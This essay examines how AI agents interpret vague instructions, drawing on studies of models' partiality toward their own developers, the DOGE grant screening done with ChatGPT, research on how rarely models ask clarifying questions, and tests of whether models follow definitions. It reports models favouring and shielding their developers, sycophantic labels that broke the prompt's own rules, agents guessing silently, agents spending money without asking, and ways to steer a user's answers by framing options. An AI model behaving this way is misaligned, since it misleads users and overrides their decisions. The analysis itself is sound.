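*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) found that models associate their own developers with positive words. In a matching task, GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google on 97.9% of the words when the prompt identified it as ChatGPT, but on 10.0% when the prompt identified it as a competing model. Two models also rated job candidates, security software and medical chatbots. They gave higher ratings to the option linked with the identity the prompt assigned them in 20 of 24 tests, though often by less than a quarter of a point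 on a seven-point scale. Instructing them to be neutral made almost no difference.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested this with real controversies and newer models. They asked 21 models from seven AI companies about 206 negative news stories concerning those companies. There were 25 types of question, including whether a story was a reason to boycott the company. Other models graded how favourable each answer was. The researchers then estimated each company's partiality, θ, with the equation

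favourability = overall mean + model + story + grader + question + θ × own + error,

where "own" is ½ if the story is about the model's developer and −½ if it is not. The terms for model and story allow for some models being kinder to every company and some stories being less damaging. A θ of 1 would mean that a company's models were completely favourable to it and completely unfavourable to the others.

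| Developer | Partiality, θ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The study found strong evidence of partiality for the first four developers and none for the other three. It could not determine the cause. A developer might have trained its models to protect its reputation, either deliberately or accidentally, for example by including employees' favourable writing in the training data. The models might also have developed this goal without anyone intending it. The newest models from the four developers tended to be less partial, but they may also be better at recognising when they are being tested.

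A small preference can change the list when a company is close to the threshold for exclusion. Suppose several AI developers have equally bad records on discrimination, which an impartial agent would score at 45 out of 100, and the agent excludes any company below 50. With the average partiality from the study added, xAI's model would score xAI at about 60 and DeepSeek's model would score DeepSeek at about 53, so neither company would be excluded. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models would still score their own developers just below 50, but both companies would pass if the starting score were 47. This is only an illustration, because the study graded discussions of news stories, not purchases. The user would have trouble noticing the effect from a single order, since Finke and Casper needed thousands of answers to measure it.

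A model can also favour its developer by rejecting evidence against it. Anthropic's models expressed doubt that a story was real in about 22% of answers about Anthropic and 9% of answers about other companies, according to a keyword search that included some false positives. Models may be more likely to doubt events after their training cutoff, although adjusting for the cutoff hardly changed the estimates of partiality. An agent that dismissed a genuine report of a lawsuit would keep a company that the user's definition excludes.

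Claude models sometimes told the user that Anthropic had made them. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 said it had a conflict of interest and declined to say whether the user should boycott Anthropic. If a shopping agent declines to judge a company, that company could stay on the list of acceptable sellers unless the agent passes the decision to the user. The user could ask another developer's model to judge Anthropic, but that model might also have a conflict of interest, because its developer could be competing for the same order.

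## A documented case: grants screened with an undefined term

In March 2025 Justin Fox, a US government employee, used ChatGPT to screen humanities grants, much as a shopping agent would screen companies. He gave it a list of grants and a contested term, DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion), which he did not define. He used its answers to help choose which grants to cancel. Grant recipients and scholarly associations, including the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), then sued. Fox had to explain his method under oath, and ChatGPT's answers became public.

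Fox worked on behalf of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump set up in 2025 to cut federal spending. The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), an agency that funds research, museums and archives. In early April, DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 of them, worth over $100 million. On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to make them.

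### The prompt and the answers

After Trump ordered agencies in January 2025 to end DEI grants, NEH staff rated awards made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "N/A" (not applicable) for promoting DEI. Fox received these ratings in March and added every grant that staff had flagged to his own DEI list. He then used ChatGPT to look for more among the 1,162 grants that staff had rated N/A.

He pasted each grant's short description into ChatGPT with the same prompt. The American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026) reproduces the prompt in full. It began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and continued "Respond factually in less than 120 characters." The answer had to begin with "Yes." or "No.", followed by "a brief explanation". The last sentence, which McMahon omits when she quotes the prompt, was an instruction not to use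 the phrases "this initiative" or "this description".

Fox admitted that he had not told ChatGPT what DEI meant and did not know how it interpreted the term. He gave it only the descriptions from the agency's spreadsheet. Cavanaugh, who led Fox's team, testified that neither of them had read the grant applications.

One of the grants paid for a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building and waste rules between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT answered "Yes" because the industry had influenced municipal officials, and added the hashtag "#DEI". The answer was about 180 characters long and began with "This description", which broke two plain instructions in the prompt.

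Another grant supported the recovery of damaged writings attributed to Moses that are not part of the Hebrew Bible. The work was technical, involving special imaging and the reconstruction of fragments, but ChatGPT classed the project as DEI because it offered insight into Jewish thought. A third grant was for digitising old medical flap books, which have moving parts, while keeping them interactive. ChatGPT's reason was "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts".

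Neither McMahon nor the plaintiffs say how many times ChatGPT answered "Yes". McMahon's figure of 1,057 grants is the total on Fox's combined list, which includes the grants that staff had flagged. The plaintiffs mention about 400 grants that neither staff nor ChatGPT had flagged. If these were all of ChatGPT's "No" answers, it answered "Yes" to roughly 760 of the 1,162 grants, or about two-thirds.

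### Staff, ChatGPT, the acting chairman and Fox

Fox sent ChatGPT only the grants that staff had cleared, so every "Yes" contradicted the staff's rating. But the agency had asked staff which grants promoted DEI, while Fox asked ChatGPT which ones related to it at all. For example, ChatGPT flagged a project to digitise African American newspapers from Los Angeles and the Bay Area, which has some connection with diversity even if it does not promote any policy.

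The staff's ratings are also an imperfect standard. They rated a book on Black and Indigenous farmers "high" partly because it discussed racial discrimination, but gave N/A to a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, the worst anti-Black violence of the years after the American Civil War. It is difficult to think of a definition of DEI that would include the book but not the documentary.

Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, saw the combined list without knowing that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons on it. On 1 April 2025 he told Fox by email that the grants rated N/A were "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI". He asked Fox to spare any grant whose stated reason showed no DEI component, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused.

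When McDonald testified in January 2026, lawyers showed him some of the reasons again. He said the one for the flap books "mischaracterizes the grant". He also saw no DEI in the newspaper project, or in the reason given for a project to align humanities courses with the careers of students, including "underserved" ones. He was testifying in a lawsuit over what his agency had done, but his answers agree with the email he had sent at the time.

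Fox's prompt did not explain what he meant by DEI. He testified that the term covered any grant about a specific minority group, by which he meant a particular ethnicity, culture, race, gender or religion. The table compares his interpretation with some of ChatGPT's answers.

| Grant | ChatGPT's reason for "Yes" | Fits Fox's own idea of DEI? |
|---|---|---|
| Ancient Jewish writings | Gives insight into Jewish thought | Yes |
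| Colfax Massacre documentary | Event affected Black civil rights | Yes |
| African American newspapers | Preserves underrepresented voices | Yes |
| Flap books | Promotes inclusivity in digitisation | No |
| Plastics history | Industry influenced city officials | No |
| Museum of metalwork | Promotes understanding and inclusivity in the field | No |
| Dutch colonial house in Albany | Celebrates the culture of the Dutch colonial period | Unclear |

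The Dutch house grant is an unclear case because it concerns a particular culture, but probably not one that Fox thought of as a minority. The list of grants to keep included projects on a German philosopher and an Italian composer.

Fox could therefore have defined the term in one sentence, though only an experiment could show how much this would have changed ChatGPT's answers. Without a definition, he got a list that included grants that didn't fit his own reading of the term, and he used them anyway.

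The order of the two reviews also made the list longer. Because ChatGPT reviewed only the grants that staff had cleared, it could add grants to the list but not remove any. This has the same effect as excluding every company that appears on any of several lists.

### Why ChatGPT answered "Yes" so often

The wording of the question probably accounts for part of the total. Any connection, however weak, satisfies "relate at all", so the threshold is much lower than it would be for whether a grant promotes DEI. ChatGPT had to begin with "Yes" or "No", so it could not report that a connection was slight. It also had to answer before explaining, so some of the explanations may be after-the-fact justifications.

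But a low threshold can't explain all the answers. ChatGPT flagged an edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". It flagged a new medical humanities course at Georgetown University for improving the well-being of students. ChatGPT didn't cite even a weak connection to DEI in either case.

ChatGPT may also have relied on a label association, which is what a model has learned in training to connect with a category's name, in this case "DEI". Many of its reasons mention inclusion, access or marginalised groups, sometimes because the description used similar words. For example, a whaling museum had asked for money to design an "inclusive" experience around a whale skeleton, and ChatGPT cited the inclusive experience as its reason. It may have been matching vocabulary without considering what the museum planned to do.

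Two projects about veterans offer better evidence of what ChatGPT associated with DEI. It answered "Yes" to a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, and "No" to a programme in which veterans, serving soldiers and other people in West Texas would read literature about war. McMahon attributes the difference to race. That is plausible, but the descriptions also differed in other ways. The first project aimed to recognise the veterans' contributions, while the second was a reading programme. Wang and Song avoided this problem by using matched hate-speech statements.

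The plaintiffs add that ChatGPT never classed a grant as DEI because it involved a white, male, heterosexual or other majority group. This would fit an idea of DEI that covers only disadvantaged groups. It could also mean that few descriptions identified their subjects in those terms, since scholars writing about Victorian poets, for example, don't usually mention that most of them were white.

McMahon suggests another explanation. She writes that it would "hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that DOGE wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them to satisfy the user. Developers call this tendency sycophancy. Fox did want such reasons, since he testified that he used ChatGPT to highlight why a grant "may relate to DEI", but the prompt did not mention cancelling anything.

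McMahon also notes that ChatGPT had no context beyond the descriptions, which makes her suggestion harder to assess. If Fox started a new conversation for each grant, ChatGPT's input would normally not have shown that there were hundreds of others. If he used one long conversation, a run of "Yes" answers could have made another more likely even without sycophancy.

Separating these explanations would require running the same grant descriptions again with one thing changed at a time. Removing the words "at all" would test the effect of that wording, and adding a definition would test how much the answers depended on ChatGPT's own idea of DEI. To test for sycophancy, a researcher could compare the answers given to a user who seemed to want the grants cancelled with those given to a user who seemed to want them kept. The researcher would also need to repeat the original prompt to find out how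 many answers change by chance. Fox did none of this, so the case can't establish how much of the problem came from the missing definition.

The case can't provide an error rate either. McMahon chose her examples to show how incoherent the classifications could be, so they may not be typical of the other answers. Fox did not ask ChatGPT about the grants that staff rated "high", so nobody knows how often it would have agreed with those ratings.

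The effect of ChatGPT's answers on the grants is also uncertain. Fox and Cavanaugh then reviewed the 400 or so grants that neither staff nor ChatGPT had flagged, and presumed that these were wasteful unless they fitted the administration's priorities. Only about 40 grants were kept in the end, so a grant that got a "No" from ChatGPT was usually cut anyway. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list to keep, so a "Yes" removed the small chance of being kept.

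### The Texas A&M course audit

In September 2025 Korry Castillo, chief strategy officer of the Texas A&M University System, varied the wording of a similar question, though not as a planned experiment. She was testing an AI tool for an audit of courses at the system's 12 universities. The audit followed a political dispute over a lesson on gender identity. Castillo repeatedly asked the tool how many courses at one of the universities discussed feminism, wording the question slightly differently each time, and got a different number each time, according to emails obtained by The Texas Tribune.

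Castillo told colleagues that either the tool was learning from her earlier queries or "we need to fine tune our requests to get the best results". Chance is another possible cause, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. To rule this out, Castillo would have had to repeat one version several times. The Tribune does not report that she did, and it does not give the numbers, so the size of the differences is unknown.

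The question was also vague. A course might "discuss" feminism for ten minutes or for a whole term. T. Philip Nichols, who studies educational technology at Baylor University, told the Tribune that asking a chatbot whether a syllabus mentions a topic reveals nothing about how the course treats it. The system expected about 20 employees to make hundreds of queries each semester. If they worded their questions differently, whether a course came under review could depend on who ran the search.

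Texas State University, which is not part of the A&M system, gave its staff more guidance. Administrators circulated a guide to wording that they thought signalled advocacy, and urged professors to drop words such as "dismantling" and "decolonizing" from course descriptions. Professors could at least read this standard and dispute it, but the university declined to explain how it had first chosen the 280 courses it told them to revise.

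Texas A&M's deputy chief information officer warned colleagues that the tool carried "an inherent risk of inaccuracy", which training could reduce but probably not eliminate. A spokesman told the Tribune the system was testing whether its prompts gave repeatable results. He said people, "not software", would make any decisions about courses.

### Who made the classification

People also made the decisions at the NEH, but the government's lawyers suggested in court that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. Fox described ChatGPT's answers as only an "intermediary step". McMahon compared the government's argument to the comedian Flip Wilson's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it," and to the excuse of a lawyer who files a brief full of cases that ChatGPT has invented.

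McMahon attributed the classifications to the government because of what DOGE did before and after ChatGPT answered. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and decided to screen for a relation to DEI. Fox then copied ChatGPT's reasons word for word into the spreadsheets he used to select grants. Neither he nor the government could point to any grant he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason. He also defended some of ChatGPT's answers under oath, including its answer about the Colfax documentary. He said the film was DEI because "It's focused on a singular race."

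McMahon concluded that AI-generated classifications count as the government's own under the Constitution when it adopts them as part of an official action. Under that conclusion, the government would be legally responsible even if ChatGPT had supplied all of the meaning of "DEI" and Fox had supplied none.

The outcome also didn't depend on whether the labels were correct, because McMahon held that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by cancelling grants for the views it thought they expressed. A careful definition might have kept the plastics history off the DEI list, but cancelling the remaining grants would still have been unlawful.

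These constitutional limits apply to the government, so the ruling does not directly cover an office manager who buys toner through an agent. A private buyer does not violate the First Amendment by refusing to deal with a wholesaler because of its views on diversity.

The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to ACLS (2026). It must still comply with the ruling during the appeal, and ACLS urged grantees to apply to have their grants reinstated. Even if the appeal court upholds the result, it may not decide whether the government can blame ChatGPT. It could uphold the result solely because DOGE had no authority over the grants, whatever tool DOGE used to choose them.

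## When models ask and when they guess

Justin Fox's prompt required a "Yes" or "No" and a brief reason, so ChatGPT could not respond by asking what he meant by DEI. The office manager's shopping agent usually has more freedom. If it finds that a toner seller has settled a sex discrimination case, it can ask, before ordering, whether settlements count. It can also state an assumption, such as "I treated settlements as evidence of discrimination", and proceed. Or it can apply its own reading as if the instruction were clear.

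When the agent asks a clarifying question before acting, the user decides how to interpret the instruction. If the agent states its assumption instead, the user can overrule it, but only if they read it before the order ships. If the agent does neither, the user may never learn that there was a choice.

*Overcoming RLHF* (2024) compares possible responses by how useful they are and how much effort they require from the user. In its example, a user asks whether their outfit suits an event. The chatbot could refuse, say yes, list every factor that might matter, ask a string of questions about height and favourite colour, or ask only about the clothes and the dress code. In a sample of 600 real queries to chatbots, more than 23% were severely underspecified.

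### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested whether models ask about ambiguity they can recognise. They gave ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba 1,000 factual questions from a published set. Human annotators had marked 575 of them as ambiguous, with an average of 4.3 possible meanings each. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films.

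When Su and Cardie asked models whether each question was ambiguous, most correctly identified around 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions, the same models typically did so more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but in at most about 5% of cases.

The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so part of their apparent success at recognizing ambiguity comes from using the label readily. GPT-4 had the opposite tendency, identifying about 90% of the clear questions but only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones. The instruction to answer may also have discouraged the models from asking for clarification, and all ten models are now old.

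Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages raised their average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but made them ask for clarification even less often. Su and Cardie suggest that the models took the passages as a sign that the question was answerable. This could be a problem for a shopping agent, which spends much of its time retrieving pages. It might take a news story about a seller's settlement as an answer to whether the seller discriminates, and so be less likely to ask whether the office manager counts settlements, which the story can't show.

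Compared with people, the models also attributed ambiguity too often to two things sharing a name and too rarely to unclear scope. For example, a question about fighting in the First World War could concern a continent or a single battle. Whether "companies" includes a seller's parent company is also a question of scope, so a model might overlook it.

Su and Cardie think the models rarely ask because their training rewards answers that human raters find helpful. That is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the training.

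### Research agents and incomplete requests

Research agents do work closer to the office manager's task, since they search many pages before reporting back. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied three such agents: DR Tulu-8B, Tongyi-DR and GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's tools. To find out what people leave out of their first queries, the team collected 203 pairs of first and final queries from three junior researchers. The final query added something in 176 pairs. Of these, 45% added a limit on scope, such as a period or place, 37% a technical term and 33% a preference about the answer.

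The team then removed the same kinds of information from complete queries in three published benchmarks. The table shows how the agents responded when all three kinds were missing. Each range covers the three benchmarks.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
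| Tongyi-DR | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

GPT-5.4 asked for clarification far more often than the other two, but mainly when the query was missing a lot of information. When the researchers removed only the limits on scope, no agent asked in more than 1.7% of runs on any benchmark. The office manager's request is closer to this milder case, because it specifies toner and lacks only the details of the condition.

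The missing details made the reports much less useful. Scores for how well a report met the original, complete request fell by 60% to 65% on one benchmark, 26% to 53% on another and 40% to 45% on the third. In one case, when a query about using a drug to treat bleeding after tonsil surgery no longer mentioned the surgery, DR Tulu's report shifted towards bleeding in the lungs and its score halved. Other omissions did no harm. DR Tulu got full marks on a query about a skin disease with or without the words "moderate-to-severe".

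The reports' citations supported their claims about as well as before, so checking the sources would not have revealed the problem. An agent could similarly give the office manager a list of excluded sellers that had all been sued, even though the manager cared only about final rulings.

In three of the four conditions, reports lost more quality when the agent stated an assumption than when it showed no sign of recognising the gap. Stating an assumption may not have caused the difference, because, as Wen and colleagues point out, the unrecognised gaps may have been easier to fill correctly. The scores also don't measure the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can correct it.

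When the query contained less information, the agents also took fewer search terms from the user's words and more from what the models had learned in training. An agent told to avoid companies that discriminate might search for "diversity rating" or "religious discrimination lawsuit", depending on what its model associates with "discriminate". By choosing those terms, it would have partly defined discrimination before reading any pages.

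### How often people ask

People don't ask about every ambiguity either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) examines 100 dialogues in which one person directed another to build a structure in a Minecraft-like world. Only the person giving directions could see the target. Clarification questions made up 3.1% of utterances, although 77% of the dialogues contained at least one. These rates can't be compared with Su and Cardie's 5%, because most utterances in a dialogue leave nothing to clarify.

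The builders usually asked about missing details of the task, such as the colour of the blocks. They almost never asked what an ambiguous phrase like "the red end" referred to. Often they placed the blocks first and then asked "like that?"

Acting first works well when mistakes are easy to fix. A builder can move a misplaced block in seconds, and one who misunderstood "the previous one" corrected the structure afterwards. The office manager can return a box of toner, but that takes longer, and the seller may keep some of the money. A refund also may not satisfy someone who objects to dealing with the firm at all.

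The models in the study sometimes asked about ambiguities that people had ignored. Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question about five of the 16 ambiguous references to objects, while the human builders asked about none. However, the builder's prompt told models to include a question whenever an instruction might be unclear, so the result doesn't show whether they would ask relevant questions by default.

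### What developers tell their models to do

Developers' published guidance leaves models a lot of discretion over when to ask. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its models, directs Claude to look for "the most plausible interpretation" of what people want. Claude should avoid making too many assumptions of its own and should "ask for clarification in cases of genuine ambiguity". Anthropic also wants Claude to respect users' right to make decisions "within their own life and purview", which presumably includes whom to boycott.

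OpenAI's equivalent is the *Model Spec*, whose October 2025 edition gives the example of an assistant that deletes all of a user's files when told to clean up their desktop. To prevent such errors, OpenAI wants the assistant to identify actions that are "sensitive to assumptions" about what the user wants, and to check with the user "as appropriate". OpenAI updated the document in August 2026, but its *Model Release Notes* do not mention a change to this guidance.

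The February 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec included a guideline headed "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". Thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists it among the lower-ranking rules. OpenAI puts more weight on acting independently for agents, which it expects to "fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects", according to its *Our approach to the Model Spec*.

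Paying a seller is a real-world side effect, so this guidance gives a shopping agent reason both to interpret the unclear instruction itself and to be careful in doing so. The terms "genuine" and "as appropriate" don't specify how much ambiguity justifies a question. One model could ask the office manager whether settlements count as evidence of discrimination, while another assumes they do and orders from someone else, and both could claim to be following the guidance.

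Agents that neither ask nor state an assumption are harder to reconcile with the guidance. GPT-5.4 did neither in more than half of its runs on the most incomplete queries, although it was using the researchers' tools rather than OpenAI's own research product. Guessing can do more harm when an agent is spending money than when it is answering an ambiguous trivia question. In a test with fake Christmas deals, some of the models spent the user's money on a deal they had called suspicious, without asking first.

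These experiments can't properly test the latest guidance. The Claude models in Su and Cardie's study are older than Anthropic's constitution, which dates from January 2026. OpenAI has tests of how well its models follow the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Spec a "north star" towards which the company keeps adjusting its models, so some gap between the Spec and the models' behaviour is expected.

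### When a question is worth asking

A question is worth asking if the loss it is expected to prevent is greater than the cost of interrupting the user. For the office manager, this condition is

q × s × n × L > c,

where q is the chance that the agent's reading differs from the manager's, s is the share of orders in which the two readings would lead to different sellers, and n is the number of orders. L is the loss from one order with the wrong seller, and c is the cost of the interruption. The formula assumes that the manager's answer settles the matter and that the agent then applies it correctly.

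Suppose the manager wants one box of pens. The agent has a 50% chance of having misread the instruction, and a misreading would change the seller in 40% of orders. The manager would pay up to $2 extra to avoid buying from the wrong seller. The expected loss from guessing is 0.5 × 0.4 × $2 = $0.40. If answering a question takes the manager two minutes and their time is worth $30 an hour, asking costs $1, so the agent should not ask.

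Now suppose the instruction covers a year of purchases, with 200 similar orders.

| | One box of pens | 200 orders in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from guessing | $0.40 | $80 |
| Cost of a two-minute question | $1 | $1 |
| Net gain from asking | −$0.60 | $79 |

With these invented figures, asking the question saves more than it costs by the third order. Even ten minutes of questions, at a cost of $5, would be worthwhile by the 13th. An agent that considers each order separately would guess 200 times, because asking costs more than it saves on a single box of pens. To see that asking is worthwhile, the agent has to recognise that the instruction will apply again.

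For the single box, the agent's best response could be to state its assumption in the order confirmation. Suppose reading the added line takes five seconds, or about 4 cents of the manager's time. If the manager catches half of the wrong guesses this way, the line prevents 20 cents of expected loss. The agent has to show the line before it pays, since afterwards the manager can only try to return the pens.

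L is the hardest value to estimate. If the manager would pay $10 to avoid the wrong seller, the expected loss on one box rises to $2 and the question becomes worth asking. Some people would refuse to put a price on avoiding that seller. The original instruction also leaves out how much the user cares, so the agent needs a default for L before it can decide whether to ask.

A model also needs a default value for the user's time. At the rates from the study that priced waiting, Gemini 2.0 Flash would value the two minutes a user spends on a question at less than 1 cent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would value them at about 37 cents. Those rates are for waiting for an appointment, which is different from answering a question, but a model that places little value on the user's time has less reason to avoid asking.

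A question is useful only if the answer could change the purchase. In the earlier example of ten invented companies, the agent could order from the paper maker without asking, because all four readings allow it. It would need to ask before booking with the airline, which two readings exclude and two allow.

Wen and colleagues recommend that agents separate uncertainty that more searching can resolve from information only the user has. This is a reason to search before asking. An agent can look up whether a seller settled a discrimination case, but only the user can decide whether a settlement is enough to exclude the seller.

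### Training models to choose their questions

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, turned this idea into a training method. They define the value of a question as

V = E[utility of the best action after the answer] − utility of the best action now,

where E is the average over the answers the user might give, and each utility is itself an expected value. Interruption is not part of V. A limit on the number of questions makes the model choose the most valuable ones instead.

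The researchers tested the method on image generation. They started with detailed descriptions of photographs, removed one to 15 details from each and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. A second model played a user who knew the full description but gave only the details the assistant asked for. The assistant, Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B model, then wrote its own description of the image. During training, its reward was the share of removed details that this description recovered.

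When the assistant could ask one question for each hidden detail, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained model recovered 78.2%. When it couldn't ask any questions, the untrained model recovered 14.8% and the trained model 13.6%. Training therefore improved the model's questions but not its ability to guess.

When the trained models could choose how many questions to ask, they still stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. Training with simulated users who lost patience did not clearly improve results with such users.

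The researchers then had 76 people try to recreate pictures with the trained and untrained models, over 456 rounds. Both models kept asking questions until the person stopped answering or reached a limit of 15. People answered an average of 2.81 questions per round with the trained model and 4.90 with the untrained one. The trained model's final images were still more similar to the originals, and its rounds took 440 seconds, compared with 534.

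The trained model's questions were also about 21 words longer. A limit on the number of questions can lead a model to put more into each one, so counting questions alone would overstate how much work the user saves. People read and wrote an average of 267 words per round with the trained model and 195 with the untrained one.

The main limitation in the office manager's case is that these participants had the target picture in front of them, so they could answer a question about the colour of a car by looking. The manager may not have considered whether a mentoring scheme for Black employees counts as discrimination until the agent asks, and the wording of the question could then influence the view they form.

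### Wording the question

A poor clarifying question for the discrimination instruction would be:

> "Should I leave out companies with a bad record on diversity?"

This question assumes that discrimination means too little diversity. The office manager who relies on the 1792 Exchange might say no, and the agent could conclude that the manager doesn't mind discrimination. A yes would not help much either, because "a bad record" is as vague as the original instruction. Asking "What do you mean by discrimination?" would be more neutral but would leave the manager to work out which details matter.

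A better question uses the records of the sellers that the agent is considering:

> "Two of the four toner sellers have records that may matter to you. Seller A settled a claim last year from a woman who said it had passed her over for promotion. It did not admit fault. Seller B runs a mentoring scheme open only to Black employees. Should I avoid A, B, both or neither, or would you prefer a different rule?"

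The manager can answer this question in one word without knowing any legal definitions. Both office managers could express their views this way, and the agent could use either answer to place the order. But the answer might not be enough for a standing instruction. A manager who wants to avoid Seller A might object to any firm that settles a discrimination claim, or only to firms accused of treating women unfairly. If the instruction will cover a year of orders, it is probably worth asking a second question about the manager's reason.

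### How the options can steer the answer

Offering options makes a question easier to answer, but it also lets whoever writes them influence the result. Suppose the agent asks the second office manager to choose between court records and the Corporate Equality Index, and leaves out the 1792 Exchange. In the example of ten invented companies, court records are the better of the two for this manager. Using them correctly excludes the bank and the hotel chain, but it also excludes the carmaker and the grocer, which the manager doesn't object to, and keeps the airline, the clothing chain and the software company, which the manager wanted to avoid. The agent could still truthfully report that the manager had chosen the definition, even though it had left out one of the options.

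Labels can have a similar effect. "Companies that fail LGBTQ+ workers" and "companies that an advocacy group rates poorly" could describe the same list, but the first presents the rating as a fact and the second makes it easier to doubt. Describing one option by its victims and another by the organisation behind it would favour the first.

The order of the options also matters, because people reading a written list tend to choose the early options somewhat more often, especially if they have no firm opinion. An agent that always lists the reading it considers most plausible first gives that reading an added advantage.

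A preselected option can influence users even more, because a user in a hurry may just accept it. Suppose 1,000 users choose between two definitions, 30% keep whichever is preselected, and the rest split evenly. The preselected definition gets 300 + 350 = 650 users and the other gets 350. If the developer preselects the other definition, the totals are reversed. The developer's choice of default therefore decides the outcome for 300 users, even though they all saw both options.

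Developers can reduce these effects by leaving every option unselected and shuffling the order for each user. The agent can describe the options in similar wording, show which sellers each would exclude and let the user write in another answer. But requiring a choice takes more of the user's time than preselecting an answer, and a full list of consequences could turn a two-minute question into a ten-minute one, which would be hard to justify for a single box of pens.

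Shuffling also lets a developer measure how much the order matters. If 45% of users choose a definition when it comes first and 35% choose it when it comes last, its position accounts for the ten-point difference. Comparing responses with and without a preselected answer would show how many users accept whatever the developer has chosen.

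## What written definitions and worked examples change

After answering a clarifying question, the office manager can add the answer to the agent's instructions so that it applies to every later order. A written definition might read, "A company discriminates if it has lost or settled a discrimination case in the past five years." A worked example might read, "The bank: exclude." Either one lets the manager, rather than the model, decide what "discriminates" means, provided that the model uses it. But the model already has its own associations with the word, and it may keep labelling sellers based on those.

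The list of excluded firms often won't show whether the model used the manager's definition of "discriminate" or the ordinary meaning. A wholesaler that lost a discrimination case last year, for example, fits both. To find out which one the model is following, a researcher has to test it on firms that fit only one.

### The swap test

Researchers create this disagreement by attaching each definition to another category's label. Suppose a prompt defines "does not discriminate" as having lost a discrimination case, and "discriminates" as never having lost one. The model then reads about a wholesaler that lost a discrimination case. It answers "does not discriminate" if it follows the definition, and "discriminates" if it follows the usual meaning of the words. With more than two labels, researchers shuffle the definitions so that no label keeps its own.

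In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran this test on three collections of political texts that people had already labelled. Each collection has a codebook that defines every category. The researchers rearranged each codebook in ten ways and had Mistral-7B, a small open model, label 1,000 texts per collection with each version.

| Texts | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label | Chose some other label | Gave no valid label |
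|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protest reports | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% |
| Reports of political violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% |
| Sentences from party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 8.6% |

On the protest reports, the model kept the original label about five times as often as it followed the new definition. The protest codebook has eight categories, so random choice would have matched the new definition 12.5% of the time. The category names, such as "rally" and "march", are also everyday words with strong associations. On the violence reports, most labels matched neither the old assignment nor the new one, so the swapped definitions seem to have disrupted the model's choices without determining them.

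A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, had the same problem. In a smaller run with 200 texts per collection and one rearrangement, it kept the original label on 57.0% of the protest reports and followed the new definition on 24.5%. It never followed the new definition on the manifestos.

Extra training on human-labelled texts also did little to make models follow changed definitions. It made two small models more accurate under the original codebooks, but it also raised the share of original labels they kept after the definitions were swapped, by between 4.6 and 29.4 percentage points. The models followed the new definitions reliably more often in only one of six combinations of model and collection, by 2 percentage points. A developer who trains a shopping agent on past decisions about companies could therefore get a model that scores better but is no easier for a user to redirect.

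### Refining a word is different from swapping it

A swapped definition requires the model to use a word against its ordinary meaning, as if "does not discriminate" meant having lost a discrimination case. An office manager's definition would only move the boundary of the category. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not measure how well models learn new boundaries. A model would therefore probably ignore the manager's definition less often than low scores on the test suggest.

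The meaning of "protest" is flexible in the same way. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares four real codebooks. One requires at least three participants and excludes online protests and events where the protesters are violent. Another has no minimum size and includes both. A report that angry youths smashed shop windows would get different labels under these two codebooks, although both definitions are recognisable uses of the word. The same is true of the two office managers' ideas of discrimination.

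Halterman and Keith distinguish three levels of definition: the bare label, a dictionary entry, and a stipulative definition, which fixes a meaning for one purpose. "Avoid companies that discriminate" supplies only the bare label. Human annotators given only the label "protest" start asking whether strikes count or how many people must attend, which forces the researcher to decide. A model can return plausible labels without raising these questions, and greater accuracy does not help if the definition is incomplete.

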